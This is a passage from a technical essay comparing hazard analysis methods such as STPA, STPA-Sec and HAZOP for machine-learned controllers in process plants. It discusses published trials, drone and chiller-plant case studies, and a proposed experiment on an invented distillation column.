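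They tried it on a simulated delivery drone that trained for 20 million time steps. Its phases were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and the published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone flew past a single tree 20 times at each wind speed. It succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 metres a second, in 95% of flights at 4.5 metres a second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90%. The researchers attribute most of the failures to steering of the wrong strength, which matches one of their unsafe control actions.

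The experiment gives engineers a useful limit, a wind speed above which the drone should not fly, but the limit is generous. Senczyszyn and colleagues consider the drone safe in winds up to 4.5 metres a second, where it failed one flight in 20. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. In still air the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, and violating the minimum separation is the first hazard on their list.

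RL-STPA covers retraining better than the other methods do. When the tests reveal a weakness, engineers change the reward or the training conditions and repeat the whole evaluation on the new version. For the drone, they added training stages with increasing wind, each 3 million steps long, but the published paper doesn't include the results. The cycle stops once a version meets the safety criteria, and the procedure has no step that restarts it when someone retrains the policy after a year in service.

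Injecting sensor faults could also expose drift, though the published list of faults includes only random noise, a partly blocked view and a delay of up to five frames. An engineer could add a constant error of 1 to 15 points to the column's level reading and record where the true level settles. The test would take an afternoon on a simulator instead of 20 weeks on the plant.

Senczyszyn and colleagues replace the control structure with the phases of the mission. An analyst who did the same for a column would study steady running, feed changes and start-up, but would no longer have a diagram showing the operator, the trip or the technician who calibrates the transmitter. Ordinary STPA requires the analyst to consider deskilling because the operator is one of the controllers, and dropping the diagram removes that requirement. Using the phase tests in addition to the diagram would avoid the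 problem.

### Adding an intruder

Security versions of STPA are older than most of these methods. In STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson presented in 2014, analysts follow the usual steps but also consider how an attacker could cause the unsafe control actions. *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020) applies a refinement of STPA-Sec to a plant that makes chilled water for buildings. The chillers run on conventional programmable controllers, not machine learning, but the study traces false information through a real type of process plant more completely than any of the three studies graded earlier.

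The control structure extends from the compressors up to federal regulators. It includes the plant engineers, who approve modifications and are responsible for operators' training, the IT department, the maintenance contractor and an outside firm whose software recommends efficient operating points. The analysis concentrates on the compressor motor, which resonates and can damage itself at certain speeds, called critical speeds. An electronic drive normally skips over these speeds. One unsafe control action is that the chiller controller does not raise the speed when the compressor is at a critical speed.

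Khan and Madnick describe three ways in which an attack could cause this:

- An intruder reprograms the drive over the network with the wrong critical speeds. They require a drive that doesn't allow this.
- A contractor unknowingly installs malicious software during routine maintenance. They require virus scans before anyone enters the plant, and a hardware device that lets monitoring data out but nothing in.
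- An intruder overrides the operator's speed settings and falsifies the screen. They require a second speed measurement that doesn't pass through the plant's control system, such as a camera pointed at a separate readout, and a paper list of the critical speeds.

By the standard used for the other studies, this counts as *analysed* for input manipulation. The third remedy would suit the column, where a camera on the separate gauge would show the true level even if an intruder controlled the policy, the screen and the alarm. Two of the three studies that omitted cyber attack appeared five years later, when a published example from a process plant was already available.

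Khan and Madnick's diagram is wide, but their analysis doesn't cover everything in it. They make plant engineers and the IT department responsible for training and require operators to learn the critical speeds, but they don't consider whether operators lose practice. They consider that somebody might falsify sensor values, but not that sensors might report false values as they age. They call their work "a very limited application", and it is ten pages long.

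Writing attack scenarios by hand also takes expertise that many plants lack. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automate part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that contain machine learning. Their main example is a system that recommends insulin doses from a patient's glucose readings. The tool extracts the names of technologies such as Bluetooth from the device's documents and searches a public database for their known weaknesses. A language model then describes how an attacker could use each weakness to feed false data to the device's model.

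The researchers tried the tool on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. All the technologies it identified were correct, and 63.2% of the weaknesses it retrieved were relevant. A language model judged the attack steps to be 95.3% accurate on average, and the slowest run took just over three minutes. The accuracy figures measure how much of the output was right, not how many attacks the tool missed, which matters more in a hazard study.

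Hallajiyan and colleagues argue that medical devices differ from industrial control, where one manufacturer typically designs both the device and the software around it. The chiller plant is a counterexample, since its chillers come from several manufacturers and different years, and an outside contractor supplies the optimisation service. A tool like this could therefore be useful in process plants too, but it would find only deliberate falsification. A glucose meter that reads a little lower each month could lead to the same wrong dose as an attack, but no database of software weaknesses would list it.

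### The case for a narrow boundary

Diagrams that cover more of a system take longer to analyze. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA high on both cost and difficulty, and ordinary STPA low on both. Hong and colleagues started from 20 stakeholder groups for the trail application, identified 1,159 hazards, merged them into 50 and designed safeguards for three. Producing the long list with a language model cost less than two dollars, but people still had to decide which hazards mattered. A company with a fixed budget might prevent more accidents by studying its operating loop thoroughly than by widening its diagram.

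Bye offers a stronger, technical defence. He describes a learned controller that held the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a PID controller had not been usable, and asks what it would take to use a learned controller in a nuclear plant. The NRC defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Bye argues that if a controller is confined to a limited set of inputs and outputs, engineers can answer the first two by testing it for its intended use. Back-up safety systems deal with the consequences if it fails, so the safety claim can rest on conventional equipment rather than on the learned controller.

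The invented column shows how much confinement can achieve. Its policy has four inputs and no memory, so an engineer could test 50 values of each input, or 6.25 million combinations, in about ten minutes at a tenth of a millisecond each. Without knowing anything about the training data, the engineer could check that the policy opens the outlet valve well beyond its resting position at every tested combination with a level above 75%. The policy trained on the false simulator learned to leave the valve alone, so it would fail this check even though it passed every test on that simulator.

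The policy could still behave oddly between the tested values, and Senczyszyn and colleagues note that proofs about neural networks become very difficult as the networks grow. If the policy also used its last ten readings of each input, it would have 40 inputs and about $10^{68}$ combinations to test. The test also doesn't show which valve position is best in an unusual upset. But for a small controller, it gives direct evidence about a specific unsafe control action and takes little enough computing to repeat for every new version.

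The argument about back-up systems is stronger if the company gives no credit to the policy or the operator and fits a second independent trip that also fails one time in a hundred. If the policy lets the level climb dangerously once a year, the column floods about once in 10,000 years. If a bad update makes this happen every month, the column still floods only about once in 830 years. Under these assumptions, neither the quality of the update nor the operators' practice decides whether the column is safe.

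The argument is stronger for some of the five hazards than for others. It is strongest for faults in the training data, because tests of the finished policy can reveal the resulting behavior regardless of its cause. It also holds for retraining, as long as engineers repeat the tests for each version and nobody changes the inputs or their units in between.

Testing doesn't protect against sensor drift or input manipulation, because a test supplies a reading and checks whether the response suits it, which assumes the reading is true. Protection against these hazards depends entirely on the back-up systems, and the column has none for low level. Testing and back-up systems also don't preserve the operators' skill. Automatic trips reduce the need for that skill only where they cover every dangerous state, and someone must still run the column while engineers investigate a suspect policy.

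Bye raises some of these objections himself. He asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, whether there are hidden links, and whether there might be common causes of failure that nobody has considered. His main example of a link is maintenance, which can introduce faults that stay hidden until an operator has to deal with them. For example, a technician might set both trips using the same wrongly calibrated instrument. The two trips would then fail together, and the figure of 10,000 years, which assumes they fail independently, would be far too high.

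Some analysts state that their scope is narrow. Barrett and colleagues consider only the operating phase, and exclude management, regulators, malicious people and systems in which the AI is the controller. Hallajiyan and colleagues consider only false data that reach a model while it is in use. Readers can then see what remains to be done, which is much harder when a study never mentions what it leaves out.

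A narrow study of the column could also list its assumptions: that the policy is a specific version, that the level transmitter was calibrated within the last eight weeks, that the trips are on a separate network, and that the operators have run the column by hand within the last month. The list would take an hour to write, and an engineer, a technician or a manager could check each item.

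## Studies that give several analysts or methods the same system

If two teams use the same method on the same plant and only one finds a hazard, the method alone can't explain the difference. Comparing two methods takes more teams. Suppose two teams apply a control HAZOP to the invented column and two others apply STPA. If both STPA teams find the drifting transmitter and both HAZOP teams miss it, the method becomes the likelier explanation, but if every team had an even chance of finding the drift, that exact split would still occur by chance one time in 16.

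If all four teams miss retraining, we can conclude little from the comparison. Perhaps neither method leads a team to consider it, or perhaps all four were told to study only the operating loop.

These studies also need a standard for what the teams should have found. Researchers have used either a real accident that the teams knew nothing about or a list of hazards that experts drew up beforehand.

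### A coolant-injection system with a known accident

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, ran a blind test of hazard analysis methods on a high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a boiling-water reactor in an emergency while the reactor is still at high pressure. *An STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) summarises the study. Specialists in each method analysed the same real design, using methods that included HAZOP, STPA, fault trees (which start from an accident and work down to its causes) and failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA (which starts from each component's possible failures and works up). The analysts did not know that an accident had already happened at a plant of that design, and only the STPA specialists found a scenario for it.

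The test was fair in two respects, since specialists applied each method and nobody could work backwards from the accident. But it scored the methods on a single accident. If seven equally good teams had taken part and only one had found the scenario, there would have been a one-in-seven chance that it was the STPA team. Each method also had only one group of specialists, so a reader can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it.

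The choice of accident may also have favoured STPA. The plant's designers had presumably used conventional methods, and the accident happened anyway, so it was probably one those methods tend to miss. A balanced test would add an accident that an earlier STPA had missed.

Leveson developed STPA, so she isn't a neutral source, and her account of the study is three sentences long. The EPRI team that presented its research on these methods to an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in September 2013 included a John Thomas, which is also the name of the STPA handbook's co-author. Specialists are the right people to apply a method, but they may also want it to do better than the others.

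The result has a plausible explanation, though. In the transcript of that meeting, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), EPRI's project manager Ray Torok says that software can cause problems even when it has no faults, for example because of an error in its requirements. In an FMEA, analysts consider how each component could fail, so they can easily overlook a component that does exactly what its designers specified. The policy that learned to leave the outlet valve alone is such a component. Its computer works, its file is intact and it scored highly in training, so an analyst looking for failures may find none.

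### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial

The NRC has to review hazard analyses that power companies submit, and in August 2021 it had its own staff try STPA. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports that 59 people took part, from summer hires to engineers with more than 20 years' experience. They learned the method in a four-day seminar. In a four-day workshop the following week, the organisers assigned them at random to groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real nuclear systems. Both systems contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to real events. The groups learned about the flaws only after handing in their results.

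Every group found real flaws. Thomas observed that groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results, but he does not report how many flaws each group found or how he measured consistency. Attendance mattered most, and professional background made little difference to how well participants learned the method. Some of the best performers were specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, although the STPA handbook warns that people used to older techniques may struggle most.

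These observations are evidence that analysts affect the results. Even when the method was the same, results varied with the size of the group, and how well people understood the method depended on how many sessions they had attended.

The trial is much weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because no group used another one. The organisers chose two systems whose flaws standard techniques had already missed, but a new HAZOP team might also have found them by looking again with more time or fewer assumptions. The groups also worked from descriptions supplied by people who knew what had gone wrong, and such descriptions can unintentionally hint at the flaw.

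Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and participants could ask an expert in the method questions throughout. The staff filled in 54 questionnaires, and everyone who answered expected STPA to produce insights that the NRC's current processes do not. These answers show enthusiasm after a well-run course but do not measure what the method finds.

In a more cautious part of the report, the participants write that a safety analysis depends on the team's competence, that the NRC needs hands-on experience to learn how much, and that the NRC has no criteria for judging that competence. They were considering safety systems that have no back-up of a different design. A company might base its safety claim for such a system largely on having found every significant hazard, so differences between teams would matter a great deal.

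One participant noted that the STPA diagram could capture unanalysed interactions by maintenance technicians, which had escaped reviewers and inspectors in the past.

### Scoring analysts against an expert list

An expert list can test whether a team finds dozens of scenarios, rather than the single one that a known accident tests. Researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia have used such lists to score several methods. An item that both the analyst and the experts listed is a hit, one that only the experts listed is a miss, and one that only the analyst listed is a false alarm. If the researchers work from a fixed set of possible risks, they can also count correct rejections, which are risks that neither the analyst nor the experts listed.

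The Matthews correlation coefficient combines the four counts into one score:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{H\,R-F\,M}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(R+F)(R+M)}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of hits, $M$ misses, $F$ false alarms and $R$ correct rejections. A perfect match with the experts scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022), Adam Hulme, Paul Salmon and colleagues tested whether analysts who repeated an analysis agreed with their own earlier work, and whether their results matched a benchmark. The study covered STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. In EAST-BL, analysts draw a network of tasks, people and information and consider what happens when a link in it breaks. In Net-HARMS, they look for risks in each task and for new risks that arise when tasks affect one another.

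Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods. An analyst who repeats an STPA of the same system may therefore produce a noticeably different list of risks.

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared EAST-BL, Net-HARMS, STPA and FRAM on a hypothetical system of hazardous manual work, with a result more favourable to STPA. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews coefficient. The three had no obvious reason to favour STPA, since researchers at their university had helped to develop Net-HARMS. However, a different analyst applied each method. This is a serious problem with the design, because analysts vary a lot and STPA's scores could be due to its analyst's skill.

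The scores depend heavily on the experts' list. Suppose researchers list 100 possible hazards for the column, and experts mark 20 of them as real. Team A reports 30 hazards and team B reports 15. The researchers later find that the experts missed five real hazards, including deskilling and a faulty model update. Team A reported all five but got no credit for them, while team B reported none.

| Scoring | Team | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | MCC |
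|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert list | A | 16 | 4 | 14 | 66 | 0.55 |
| Original expert list | B | 13 | 7 | 2 | 78 | 0.70 |
| Corrected list | A | 21 | 4 | 9 | 66 | 0.68 |
| Corrected list | B | 13 | 12 | 2 | 73 | 0.60 |

Team B appears better when scored against the original list, and team A appears better against the corrected one, although neither team changed its analysis. If the experts limit the system to the operating loop, the scoring penalises any team that looks beyond it.

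In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with a benchmark. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses. The researchers also asked subject-matter experts to examine the false alarms, and the experts judged that some might be credible risks.

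Pooling several analysts' findings raises the chance of catching a hazard. If each analyst has a 30% chance of finding a hazard and they work independently, the chance that at least one of four finds it is 76% ($1-0.7^4$). This fits the NRC's experience with groups of four or more. Pooling also combines the analysts' mistakes, so someone has to remove them from the combined list. It does not help with hazards that no analyst is looking for. If a manager has told all four to study only the running plant, each analyst's chance of finding a fault in the training data may be close to zero, and so may the group's.

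Hulme and colleagues tested people who were using methods designed for work systems, not for learned controllers in process plants. The result that transfers best is that one analyst's list is a sample of what the method can produce. The amount of variation could be different for an experienced team with a chair, a plant file and several weeks.

### Whether STPA finds everything the older methods find

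Leveson claims in *An STPA Primer* that the causes STPA identifies are "a superset of those identified by other techniques". This could mean that an STPA analyst can express any hazard that a HAZOP or fault-tree analyst can, or that a team using STPA will in practice find everything a HAZOP team would have found, and more. A company deciding whether to drop its HAZOPs needs the second to be true.

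Two of Leveson's cases directly support the practical claim. In one, the Japanese space agency JAXA applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, plus hazardous interactions among astronauts, software and two mission control centres. In the other, MIT researchers found all the causes listed in the official analysis of a new air-traffic procedure, and many that it had omitted. Leveson and Thomas co-wrote the papers she cites for both cases. The older analyses existed before the STPA teams began, and a team that can consult an earlier list can easily avoid missing anything on it.

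Her most striking example is a blood-gas analyser, a medical device that its maker recalled after a serious incident. A team spent a year on an FMEA and found 75 hazardous scenarios, none of which led to the behaviour behind the recall. One person spent two weeks on an STPA and found 175, nine of which did. Finding those nine is impressive, although it is unclear from the account whether the STPA analyst already knew about the recall. The totals are less informative, because the 175 scenarios may not include the FMEA's 75.

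Counting scenarios also favours a method that divides its results finely. The invented HAZOP line for high level lists one cause, "the policy leaves both valves where they were". An STPA team could write the same problem as an unsafe control action for each valve, with three loss scenarios for each action. The STPA team would then have six entries and the HAZOP team one, for the same hazard.

A single hazard that a HAZOP team finds and an STPA team misses would refute the practical claim. Suppose the outlet pump on the column stops and liquid from the next vessel flows back up the line. A HAZOP team finds this almost automatically by combining *reverse* with *flow*. An STPA team can include it as a loss scenario, since liquid could then rise above the lowest tray, but someone has to think of it, because no controller commands a reverse flow and no arrow on the control diagram represents one.

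The reliability results are also hard to reconcile with the practical claim. If an analyst's second STPA omits risks that were in the first, one STPA doesn't reliably include all the risks that even the same analyst would find in another. EPRI concluded from its research on digital control systems that no single method was adequate, and Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS. NRC staff likewise described STPA and probabilistic risk assessment as complementary.

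STPA specialists have repeatedly found serious design flaws that conventional analyses missed, especially where every component worked as designed. Most of the published examples come from people who developed or taught STPA, but the comparison by McCormack and colleagues does not, and it supports the same conclusion.

### Comparisons on process plants

Published arguments about HAZOP and STPA are often based on the methods' rules. Paul Baybutt of Primatech described HAZOP's weaknesses in *A critique of the hazard and operability (HAZOP) study* (2015). The Finnish research centre VTT reviewed HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA for use on nuclear control systems. Such reviews can explain why a team might miss something, but they can't show how often teams do, because a good chair may make up for a method's weaknesses and a tired team may fail to use its strengths.

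Lynas and Haight, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, come closer to a test on process plants. They assessed four methods, including FMECA (an FMEA that also ranks how critical each failure is) and STPA, on three cases: driverless haulage, automated longwall mining and remote control of processing plants. Using several systems improves on the EPRI design, because a method that does well on a truck may do badly on a plant. They also asked which methods users accept, which matters because a company is unlikely to finish an analysis that its engineers dislike. But HAZOP was not among the methods they describe as traditional, and a processing plant that people run remotely has no training data or policy versions, so that case can't show whether a method would overlook them.

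None of the comparisons of methods described here covered a learned controller. Scoring teams against later accidents, as EPRI and the NRC did, would also be difficult for such controllers, because even the well-documented ENEOS Materials column has no published accident to check the teams' findings against.

### A test for learned controllers

A suitable experiment would give many teams the same plant and vary the method and the study boundary separately. Twenty-four teams of four could study the invented column, half with a control HAZOP and half with STPA. Within each half, six teams would be told to study only the operating loop, and the other six to study anything that could change how the column is controlled over the next five years. The wider instruction must not mention retraining or practice, because that would reveal the answers.

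Every team would receive the same file, containing the plant drawings, the calibration log, the list of released policy versions, a network diagram and the operators' rota. Without those documents, a team might miss a hazard for lack of facts. The organisers should also assign teams to methods at random, give them equal training time, and have an advocate of each method teach it.

Scorers would grade each of the five hazards as absent, named or analysed, without knowing which instruction a team received. A HAZOP worksheet looks different from an STPA, so the format could reveal the instruction, and someone would first have to rewrite each finding as a plain sentence. Independent engineers would then judge any findings the organisers had not anticipated, so that teams would not lose marks for reporting them.

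The table shows four possible results for retraining, as the number of teams out of six that analyse it.

| HAZOP, narrow | HAZOP, wide | STPA, narrow | STPA, wide | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | The boundary |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | The method, once the boundary allows the hazard |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Differences between teams |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither method leads to it, or the file gave too little to go on |

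The experiment would detect an effect of the boundary more easily than a difference between methods. In the top row, 10 of the 12 teams given the wide instruction analyse retraining, compared with 1 of the 12 given the narrow one. If the instruction made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. In the second row, the two methods differ by 5 teams to 1 under the wide instruction, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 12. The organisers would need more teams to compare the methods properly.

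If each of the 96 analysts spent eight days, the combined length of the NRC's seminar and workshop, even this version would take the teams 768 working days, or about three and a half years of one person's time. The organisers could halve that by testing only STPA with the two instructions. They would then learn whether the boundary matters, but nothing about HAZOP.

The experiment should also measure whether the wide instruction makes teams miss other hazards. A team with eight days and a long list of topics might overlook the column's lack of a low-level trip. If teams with the narrow instruction find the missing trip more often, companies would have a reason to study the operating loop first and the development loop separately. The experiment could check this by giving some of the wide teams twice as long and seeing whether they find both the missing trip and the retraining hazard.
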